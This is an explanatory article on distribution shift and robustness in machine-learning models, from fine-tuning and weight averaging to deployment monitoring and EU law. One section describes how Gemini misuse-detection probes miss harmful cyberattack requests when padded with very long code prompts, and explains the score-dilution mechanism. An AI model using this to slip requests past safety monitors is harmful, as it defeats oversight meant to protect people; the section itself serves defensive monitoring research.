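Kumar and colleagues' remedy is to train the last layer first, with the other layers fixed, and then fine-tune the whole network. In the example, the first stage moves v from 0 to 1. The error on the training data is then zero, so the second stage leaves b₁ unchanged and the cat's score stays at 0.1. In a real network some error remains, so the features still change, but the last layer is already fitted to them when fine-tuning of the whole network begins. Using CLIP's written class names to initialize the last layer, instead of random values, may have a similar effect.

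This remedy addresses distorted features but not biased data, since a last layer trained on biased data learns the bias too. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested both versions under the misleading tint and the changed class frequencies, and neither was more robust than ordinary full fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning very little can also preserve robustness. A low learning rate or only a few passes through the data kept CLIP more robust than expected, even under the misleading tint. But its accuracy was usually lower both before and after the shift, so high effective robustness again did not guarantee a better model.

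### Averaging the weights before and after fine-tuning

Wortsman and colleagues (2021) proposed combining the original model with the fine-tuned one. The simplest version averages each weight θ in the network:

θ_mixed = (1 − α) · θ_before + α · θ_after

A mixing weight α of 0 gives the original model, and α = 1 gives the fine-tuned one. A value in between can be better than either, and a simple classifier shows why.

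Suppose the model uses three cues: body shape, ear shape and setting. Each varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. Body shape and ear shape both average +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Setting averages +1.3 for cats and −1.3 for dogs in the team's data, but 0 for both after the shift. The original model gives the three cues weights of 1, 0 and 0. Fine-tuning changes these to 1, 1 and 1.3, the best weights for the team's data.

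| Mixing weight α | Accuracy before the shift | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.25 | 93.9% | 87.6% |
| 0.5 | 96.5% | 87.7% |
| 0.75 | 97.2% | 86.5% |
| 1 (fine-tuned model) | 97.3% | 85.1% |

During fine-tuning, the model learned to use ear shape, which remained useful, and the setting, which later stopped being useful. Halving both changes lowers the score by 0.8 points before the shift and raises it by 2.6 points after it. These figures depend on the invented numbers, and if the setting became misleading rather than uninformative, the original model would do best after the shift.

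According to Cohen-Wang and colleagues, earlier work found that averaging can improve robustness, sometimes without reducing accuracy on the original distribution. Unlike training the last layer first, averaging can help even when biased data cause the errors, because the original model never learned from those data.

Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights has two requirements. The original model must already be able to perform the task, as CLIP can through its class names. If its last layer is random, including it in the average adds nothing useful. The two sets of weights must also come from the same network, since separately trained networks may use corresponding weights for unrelated purposes. A team can instead average the predictions of any two models, but then it has to run both.

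The team needs examples from the shifted conditions to choose α well. In the table, choosing α on a validation set from the original distribution would give α = 1, which loses the whole benefit. Without shifted examples, the team can decide in advance how much ordinary accuracy it will give up, for example one point, and take the smallest α that stays within that limit.

### Newer and more specialised models

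A model that is newer or made for a particular field isn't always more robust. For example, the satellite encoders that Lehmann and colleagues tested were less well calibrated under cloud than general encoders when both received the same colour channels.

*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo et al., 2026) compared nine pre-trained models for tabular data. These models don't need fine-tuning because they use labelled rows, given as context, to predict the labels of new rows without changing any weights. The paper tested them on voter turnout in a new region, lead in the blood of children from households at a different poverty level, and repayment of home loans.

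Models pre-trained on real tables had a median AUC under shift of about 0.78, compared with 0.77 for those pre-trained on synthetic tables. But the AUC of the models pre-trained on real tables fell slightly more when the distribution changed, by 0.019 on average compared with 0.012. Their advantage under shift came from being more accurate before the shift, as it did for most of the models in *Accuracy on the Line*.

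Differences this small are weak evidence. Two models were too demanding to run on the voting data, so the groups weren't compared on all the same tests. The paper places one of these models, TabFM, in the real-data group but also describes it as trained on synthetic tables. The home-loan test had only 278 rows from the original distribution. Even with equal numbers in both classes, an AUC of 0.72 on that many rows has a margin of error of about 0.06, which is as large as the biggest drop in the study.

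Loza and colleagues call the home-loan case a label shift. A pure label shift would not change a fixed model's AUC, which does not depend on how common each class is. Any real drop in AUC must therefore come from a change in the applicants within each class. They also did not test ordinary tree-based models under the same conditions, so their results can't show whether pre-training makes tabular models more robust than those models.

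Radiology offers a more favourable example. In *nnFoundation*, Harsy, Wald and colleagues (2026) pre-trained two networks on 2.1 million three-dimensional scans from 125 sources by having them reconstruct hidden parts of the scans, which requires no labels. They then fine-tuned these networks and several other models to outline organs or diseased tissue, and tested them on data from different hospitals, scanners or patients. The table gives averages over seven such shifts. The Dice score measures the overlap between the predicted and correct outlines, from 0 to 100.

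| Model | Dice, original source | Dice, new source | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| nnFoundation (convolutional) | 84.4 | 74.9 | 88.8% |
| Trained from scratch | About 80.5 | 70.4 | 87.4% |
| Merlin | 81.4 | 70.5 | 86.7% |
| CURIA | 71.7 | 62.7 | 87.5% |

(The 80.5 is calculated from the other two figures in its row.) Pre-training raised the score on new sources by 4.5 points, a useful improvement for a medical task. Most of the gain again came from higher accuracy overall, since the drop was only slightly smaller. Merlin and CURIA are also pre-trained on medical images, but on new sources Merlin did no better than a network trained from scratch, and CURIA did much worse. CURIA still retained a slightly larger share of its original score than the network trained from scratch, so choosing between them by that share would mean choosing CURIA, which is 7.7 points worse.

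How well the network suited the task also mattered. On diagnostic classification, pre-training raised the AUC of the team's transformer by 8.3 points but lowered the performance of their convolutional network. On scans of the pancreas, which have much coarser resolution in one direction, pre-training raised the Dice score of a fixed network design from 56.5 to 61.8. Adapting the design to the scans gave 63.7 without pre-training and 67.0 with it.

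Harsy and colleagues removed scans from the pre-training data that were exact copies of test scans. This was the right precaution, but CLIP's history suggests that it may not be enough. Other scans from the same hospitals or scanners could remain, so some of the "new" sources may not have been entirely new to the model. Independent partners who tested the model on their own data also found gains, mostly where they had few labelled scans, so overlap is less likely to explain the whole benefit. The team did not separate the effects of scale, variety and data selection, so the results don't show that a larger collection alone would help further.

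### What to check before choosing

A few hundred labelled examples from the conditions in which the model will be used are more informative than a public ranking. The team can first look at the errors its current model makes on them. If the errors occur mostly on inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as pictures from a new scanner, a different pre-trained model may help. If they occur on rare combinations that the training data do contain, the team should focus on balancing the training data or using a small unbiased set.

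The team should then find out whether the pre-training data included the condition in question. If the developer has published the data, the team can search it for copies of the test images, similar images, and other images in the same style or from the same type of device. Many developers don't publish their data, and in that case the safest test examples are ones that have never been on the web. The model can't have trained on those examples, although it may have trained on others from the same kind of source.

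The comparison should include a well-tuned model without pre-training. In the radiology tests, this baseline would have ruled out CURIA. To compare the candidates fairly, the team should try the same methods on each: full fine-tuning, retraining the last layer before fine-tuning the whole model and, where possible, averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones. It can then keep the candidate with the highest accuracy on the shifted examples.

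The test set must be large enough to distinguish the models being compared. Suppose two models are tested on the same 500 images and exactly one of them is right on 15% of the images. The difference between their accuracies has a margin of error of about √(0.15/500) · 1.96, or 3.4 points. A 5-point lead is probably real, but a 2-point lead is not a good reason to prefer the larger or more expensive model. If the team uses the images to choose among many candidates or mixing weights, it needs a fresh set to measure the chosen model's accuracy.

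Besides accuracy, a team choosing a model has to consider memory use and security. Loza and colleagues could not run LimiX on all 37,548 rows of voting data, even with 47 gigabytes of graphics memory. If attacks are likely, the team has to test for them separately, because CLIP's broad training data did not protect it from tiny worst-case changes to its inputs.

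## What happens to robustness after deployment

Checks before release cover conditions the team thought of. After release, the people, devices and habits that produce the inputs keep changing, and the correct answers for those inputs often arrive late or not at all.

### A sepsis alarm outside its developer's tests

The Epic Sepsis Model estimates the risk that a hospital patient will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, the medical-records company that sells it, had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) reports an AUC of 0.63 on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

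Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. The model raised an alarm in 6,971 stays, or 18%, but caught only 843 of the sepsis cases. It missed two thirds of them, and only 12% of its alarms were correct. The two evaluations defined sepsis differently, so differences between hospitals may not explain the whole gap in AUC. Epic revised the model in 2022 and began advising hospitals to train it on their own data before using it.

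### New users and new prompts

Language models receive requests in whatever form their users choose. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) used a procedure they call LENS to study what happens when the users or their habits change. They took the first prompt and reply from each of 479,000 English conversations in WildChat, a collection of conversations with OpenAI models from April 2023 to May 2024. WildChat's users got free access to the models in return for sharing their data.

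The team divided the prompts by time (12 consecutive periods), by user group (eight groups, based on when people started using the service and how much they wrote) and by place (nine, including California, Moscow and Tokyo). They paired training data from one part with test prompts from another, which gave 192 settings. They fine-tuned three base models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on each of the 27 different training sets, for a total of 81 models.

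Each model was compared with a second copy of the same base model, fine-tuned on data that included the target period, group or place. Both answered the same 100 target prompts, and GPT-4o judged which answer to each prompt was better.

| What changed | Settings | Similarity of prompts (MAUVE) | Lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
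| Place | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

(The paper also rounds the user-group loss rate to 88%. Two random samples of prompts had a MAUVE similarity of 0.96, where 1 means identical.)

The average loss rate of 73% doesn't measure how much quality fell, because GPT-4o recorded which answer was better but not by how much. A model whose answers were always slightly worse would lose every comparison. The experiment also didn't compare a model's answers to unfamiliar prompts with its own answers to familiar ones.

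In the test of changes over time, the models lost 54% of comparisons, excluding ties (50% would mean no difference). They lost more often as the gap between training and use grew. This test was milder than those for user groups and places, where the competing models trained entirely on target data. For the eighth period, for example, the competing model trained on a sample from all eight periods, so only about an eighth of its data came from the target period.

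The loss rates of 87% and 88% are probably higher than they would be for new people who join a known group. Seegmiller and Preum kept the test prompts out of training, but the same person could have written prompts in both sets. High-volume users often reused templates, and two of the paper's examples from Pennsylvania are requests for scripts about college sports that could well come from one person. A model trained on someone's earlier requests has an advantage on the rest, just as it does when a random split puts the same patient's data in both the training and test sets.

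The 14-billion-parameter model lost about as often as the smaller ones. Since its competitor was equally large, this doesn't show whether its answers were better or worse than the smaller models' answers. The study is most relevant to a company that fine-tunes a small model on one set of customers and then gains another set. It is weak evidence about much larger general-purpose models.

### When inputs get longer

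A simple change, such as longer inputs, can make a classifier fail. Google DeepMind uses small classifiers called probes to detect requests to its Gemini models for help with cyberattacks. A probe takes as input the numbers that the language model already computes internally for each token (a word or part of one), so it adds little computation. For *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues trained probes on short prompts and tested them on long ones, made by adding large amounts of program code to short requests. The harmless long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens.

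| Classifier | Misuse missed, short prompts | Misuse missed, long prompts | False alarms, harmless long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, short training prompts | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe with long-prompt training | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Rolling-window probe, short training prompts | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

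Averaging a probe's scores over all tokens dilutes the signal in long prompts. Suppose a suspicious request has 50 tokens that score 4 each, all other tokens score −1, and the probe raises an alarm when the average is above zero. In a prompt of 100 tokens the average is 1.5, but in a prompt of 10,000 tokens it is −0.98, so the probe raises no alarm. An attention probe gives relevant tokens more weight, but that evidently wasn't enough to prevent the dilution.

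The rolling-window probe calculates a weighted average over every ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest one, so the rest of the prompt can't dilute it. But a longer prompt gives more chances for a false alarm. If each window independently had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a false alarm, a prompt with 900,000 windows would have a 59% chance of at least one. Two other probes that used the highest single-token score flagged 44% and 82% of harmless long prompts.

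Training on long prompts worked slightly better than the new design but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, because the data did not fit in the processors' memory. Kramár and colleagues also combined the rolling-window probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which judged only the roughly 8% of cases where the probe was uncertain. Across all tests combined, this pairing had a lower error than either classifier alone, although the error bars were wide. The long prompts were artificial, so the error rates on real traffic could differ. Google used the findings when it added probes to its public Gemini service.

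### Comparing old and new inputs

Monitoring usually starts with the inputs, because a team has those immediately. One method trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones:

1. Take equal numbers of inputs from the training data and from recent use.
2. Label them "old" and "new", and train a classifier on most of them.
3. Test the classifier on the rest.

If the inputs have not changed since training, a classifier trained to tell recent inputs from an equal number of training inputs will be right about half of the time. With 2,000 test inputs, its accuracy will exceed 51.8% by chance only 5% of the time. A team that runs this test weekly with that threshold should expect two or three false alarms a year.

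Anomaly detectors score one input at a time, so they can miss a change in proportions that this comparison would detect. If the number of influenza patients triples in winter, for example, each patient may still resemble those in the training data.

For text, MAUVE gives a similarity score instead of a yes-or-no answer. A language model first turns each prompt into a list of numbers. The method then sorts old and new prompts into the same set of clusters, which gives two lists of shares, P and Q. It mixes them in varying proportions,

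R = λP + (1 − λ)Q

and measures the KL divergence of P and of Q from each mixture. The area under the resulting curve is the score. Seegmiller and Preum calculated it from 1,000 prompts on each side.

Neither method measures how much a shift harms the model's performance. A classifier can separate old images from new ones perfectly because the file format changed, even if the model's accuracy stayed the same. In the LENS results, prompts from different user groups were slightly more alike than prompts from different periods, yet the loss rate was twice as high for changes of user group. MAUVE was more informative for comparing shifts of the same kind. Prompts from Tokyo and California had a fairly high similarity of 0.54, and models trained on the Tokyo prompts and tested on the California ones had a loss rate of 77%, compared with an average of 88% for changes of place.

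Neither method can detect a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

The next step is to estimate how many of the new predictions are wrong before anyone has labelled the data. If a model is 90% accurate on validation data, average thresholded confidence (ATC) sets a threshold so that 90% of the validation predictions have a confidence above it, say 0.7. If only 78% of this month's predictions are above 0.7, ATC estimates this month's accuracy at 78%. Another method, Agreement, bases its estimate on how often several models give the same answer.

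*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such estimators on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, it used rank correlation to compare the models' order by estimated accuracy with their order by true accuracy. A correlation of 1 means the orders are the same, and −1 means they are reversed. The paper counted an estimator as effective above 0.7. COTT, the third estimator in the table, compares the mix of predicted classes with the mix of true classes in the validation data.

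| Shifted dataset | ATC | Agreement | COTT | Effective estimators (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C (corruptions) | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 9 |
| Repeat of the ImageNet collection | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 5 |
| Wildlife cameras, new locations | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Tumour slides, new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 0.22 | 0.47 | −0.88 | 1 |
| CelebA, worst group | 0.39 | 0.16 | −0.83 | 0 |
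| CheXpert, worst group | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.85 | 1 |

The estimators did best on artificial corruptions, the main test in earlier papers, and worst on groups that contradict a spurious correlation. Yu and colleagues attribute the failures to overconfidence. For example, a CelebA model that has learned to associate blond hair with women misclassifies blond men with high confidence.

In the earlier example of cats and dogs, a model that uses only the setting gives "cat" a probability of 90% for every indoor photograph and 10% for every outdoor one. Half of the photographs are indoors both before and after the reversal, so the model's confidence and its mix of predictions stay the same. Its accuracy falls from 90% to 10%, and no estimator that uses only its predictions can detect the drop. Adding other models doesn't help if they use the same shortcut, because they will agree on the wrong answers.

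COTT probably fails for a different reason. The worst group in Waterbirds contains only waterbirds, so a perfect model predicts the same class for every image. This is very different from the class mix in the validation data, so COTT gives the best models the worst estimates. To check whether having only one class was the whole problem, Yu and colleagues applied five other estimators to single classes from a dataset without a strong spurious correlation. The average rank correlations for the seven classes were between 0.64 and 0.79, which supports their view that spurious correlations also contribute to the problem.

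An estimator can have a rank correlation of 1 and still be unreliable for monitoring. A team with one deployed model needs to know whether its accuracy has fallen, for example from 90% to 80%. An estimator that is 15 points too high for every model ranks them perfectly but would miss that fall.

### Labelling a sample

Someone therefore has to label some of the new inputs. With 400 random examples and an accuracy of 90%, the margin of error is about 3 points, which is small enough to detect a large drop. But a group that makes up 5% of the inputs will have only about 20 examples in the sample.

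A team can label more of the inputs that look unusual, as long as it corrects for this when calculating the error rate. Suppose a detector flags 1,000 of 10,000 inputs, and the team labels 200 flagged and 200 unflagged ones. If the model gets 30% of the first set and 5% of the second set wrong, its overall error rate is

0.1 · 30% + 0.9 · 5% = 7.5%

Simply averaging the 400 results would give 17.5%.

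Labels can also take a long time to arrive. A lender may not know for years whether a borrower will repay, and the model that made the decision may no longer be in use by then. Early signs such as missed payments are available sooner, but their relationship to the final outcome can shift too.

### Retraining or falling back

If the errors come from a new kind of input, the team can add labelled examples of it and keep the old training data. If the correct answers have changed, the team has to relabel or remove examples with outdated labels, or the model will learn the wrong rule from them. In either case, the team should also test the new version on familiar inputs, since retraining may have made it worse on those.

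Collecting labels and retraining take time, so the team needs a fallback until the new model is ready. It can send the affected inputs to a person or a larger model, as Google did with uncertain cases, or switch the system off for those inputs. Returning to the previous version of the model helps if an update caused the errors, but not if real-world conditions have changed.

### Shift that the system causes

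Retraining can make a model worse if its predictions have influenced the new data. Suppose 100 patients trigger a sepsis alarm, 60 of them would develop sepsis without treatment, and early treatment prevents half of those cases. The records then show 30 cases among 100 alarms, so the alarm seems half as precise as it is. A model retrained on these records will underestimate the risk associated with the warning signs. If it then stops raising the alarm, patients with those signs may go untreated.

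Including the treatment in the data helps, but doctors choose whom to treat, so treated and untreated patients are not directly comparable. Running the model silently in some wards gives cleaner evidence, at least if it is still unclear whether the alarm benefits patients.

Lenders have a related problem, because they see repayments only from the applicants they approved. If the model wrongly rejects everyone in some group, no later data will reveal the error. Approving a small random share of the rejected applicants would supply the missing outcomes, at the cost of some bad loans.

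Users also adapt to the system. In a small, exploratory comparison of WildChat prompts, Seegmiller and Preum found that later prompts tended to be longer and to give more detailed formatting instructions. They suggest that users' expectations changed as they learned what the models could do. If so, a model's success can change the inputs it receives, even if no one retrains it.

### Shift in the middle of a task

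A robot may have to cope with a shift within seconds, which leaves no time to label data or retrain. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tested 17 robot policies (models that turn camera images and instructions into movements) on eight simulated tabletop tasks. The tests included 22 kinds of change introduced before a task started and 20 introduced during it, such as moving the target object, blocking the camera's view or disturbing the robot's arm.

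Without changes, the policies succeeded in 64% to 98% of attempts. Changes during the task lowered success by 26.5 points on average, and changes before it lowered success by about 32 points. The two sets contain different changes, so these averages don't show which timing is harder. Matched pairs of changes gave mixed results. LingBot-VA succeeded in 57% of attempts when the place to put the object moved beforehand and in 29% when it moved during the task. It succeeded in 6% of attempts when the camera changed beforehand and in 61% when the camera changed during the task, perhaps because it could complete part of the task before the change.

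The benchmark also tried three responses to a mid-task change on five policies. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Policy | No change | Change, robot simply continues | Change, then pause | Change, then replay of recorded actions | Change, then return to the earlier pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 64.6% | 48.9% | 23.8% | 33.0% |
| π0.5 | 93.3% | 73.8% | 92.7% | 49.7% | 74.5% |
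| Anchor-Align | 91.3% | 61.6% | 89.7% | 44.8% | 62.5% |
| FastWAM | 97.8% | 70.1% | 94.4% | 49.2% | 69.7% |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.5% | 72.2% | 98.2% | 49.2% | 74.7% |

Pausing brought four of the five policies to within 4 points of their success rates without any change. Replaying actions from an undisturbed attempt did badly, as one would expect when the object has moved. The simulator provided the exact time of each change, but a real robot would have to detect the change first. Even with correct detection, the fallback would have hurt OpenVLA-OFT, so a team has to test it with its own policy.

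Some combinations of changes were much harder than either change alone. In one case, the five policies succeeded in 70% to 88% of attempts with the first change and 87% to 99% with the second, but in only 9% to 13% with both. If the failures were independent, success would have been at least 60%. The combination may also have made most of the eight tasks practically impossible, which would explain why such different policies had such similar scores.

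Fine-tuning π0.5 on eight other tasks raised its average success rate over five kinds of change from 47.9% to 70.1%. More than two thirds of that gain came from tests with obstacles in the robot's path, where success rose from 19.8% to 96.3%. With altered camera positions, success rose only from 8.1% to 20.8%, while Cosmos Policy reached 57.1% without this training.

### Legal duties in the European Union

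The EU's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to address several of these problems. Under Article 10, training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. The data must also reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system, to the extent that its purpose requires. Developers have to check the data for gaps and possible biases.

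Measuring worst-group accuracy may require personal data such as ethnicity. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a recent amendment, the AI Omnibus, extends the legal basis for processing some personal data to detect bias.

*Article 15*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The European Commission's *Article 15* page adds that backup or fail-safe plans are one way to achieve robustness. Developers of systems that keep learning after release must eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs. This would cover the lender's missing repayments. The article separately addresses attackers who exploit a system's vulnerabilities.

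None of these provisions sets a minimum accuracy or names the shifts a system must withstand. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in them. Until technical standards define an "appropriate" level, developers will have to justify their own choice of tests.

As of October 2026, these duties do not yet apply. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and, according to the National Law Review, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, education and credit. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, including medical devices. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the Act's general application date did not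 change, so other parts already apply.

Article 111 exempts most systems on the market before the relevant date unless their design later changes significantly. A team that retrains such a system to correct for drift will need to check whether the update counts as a significant change.
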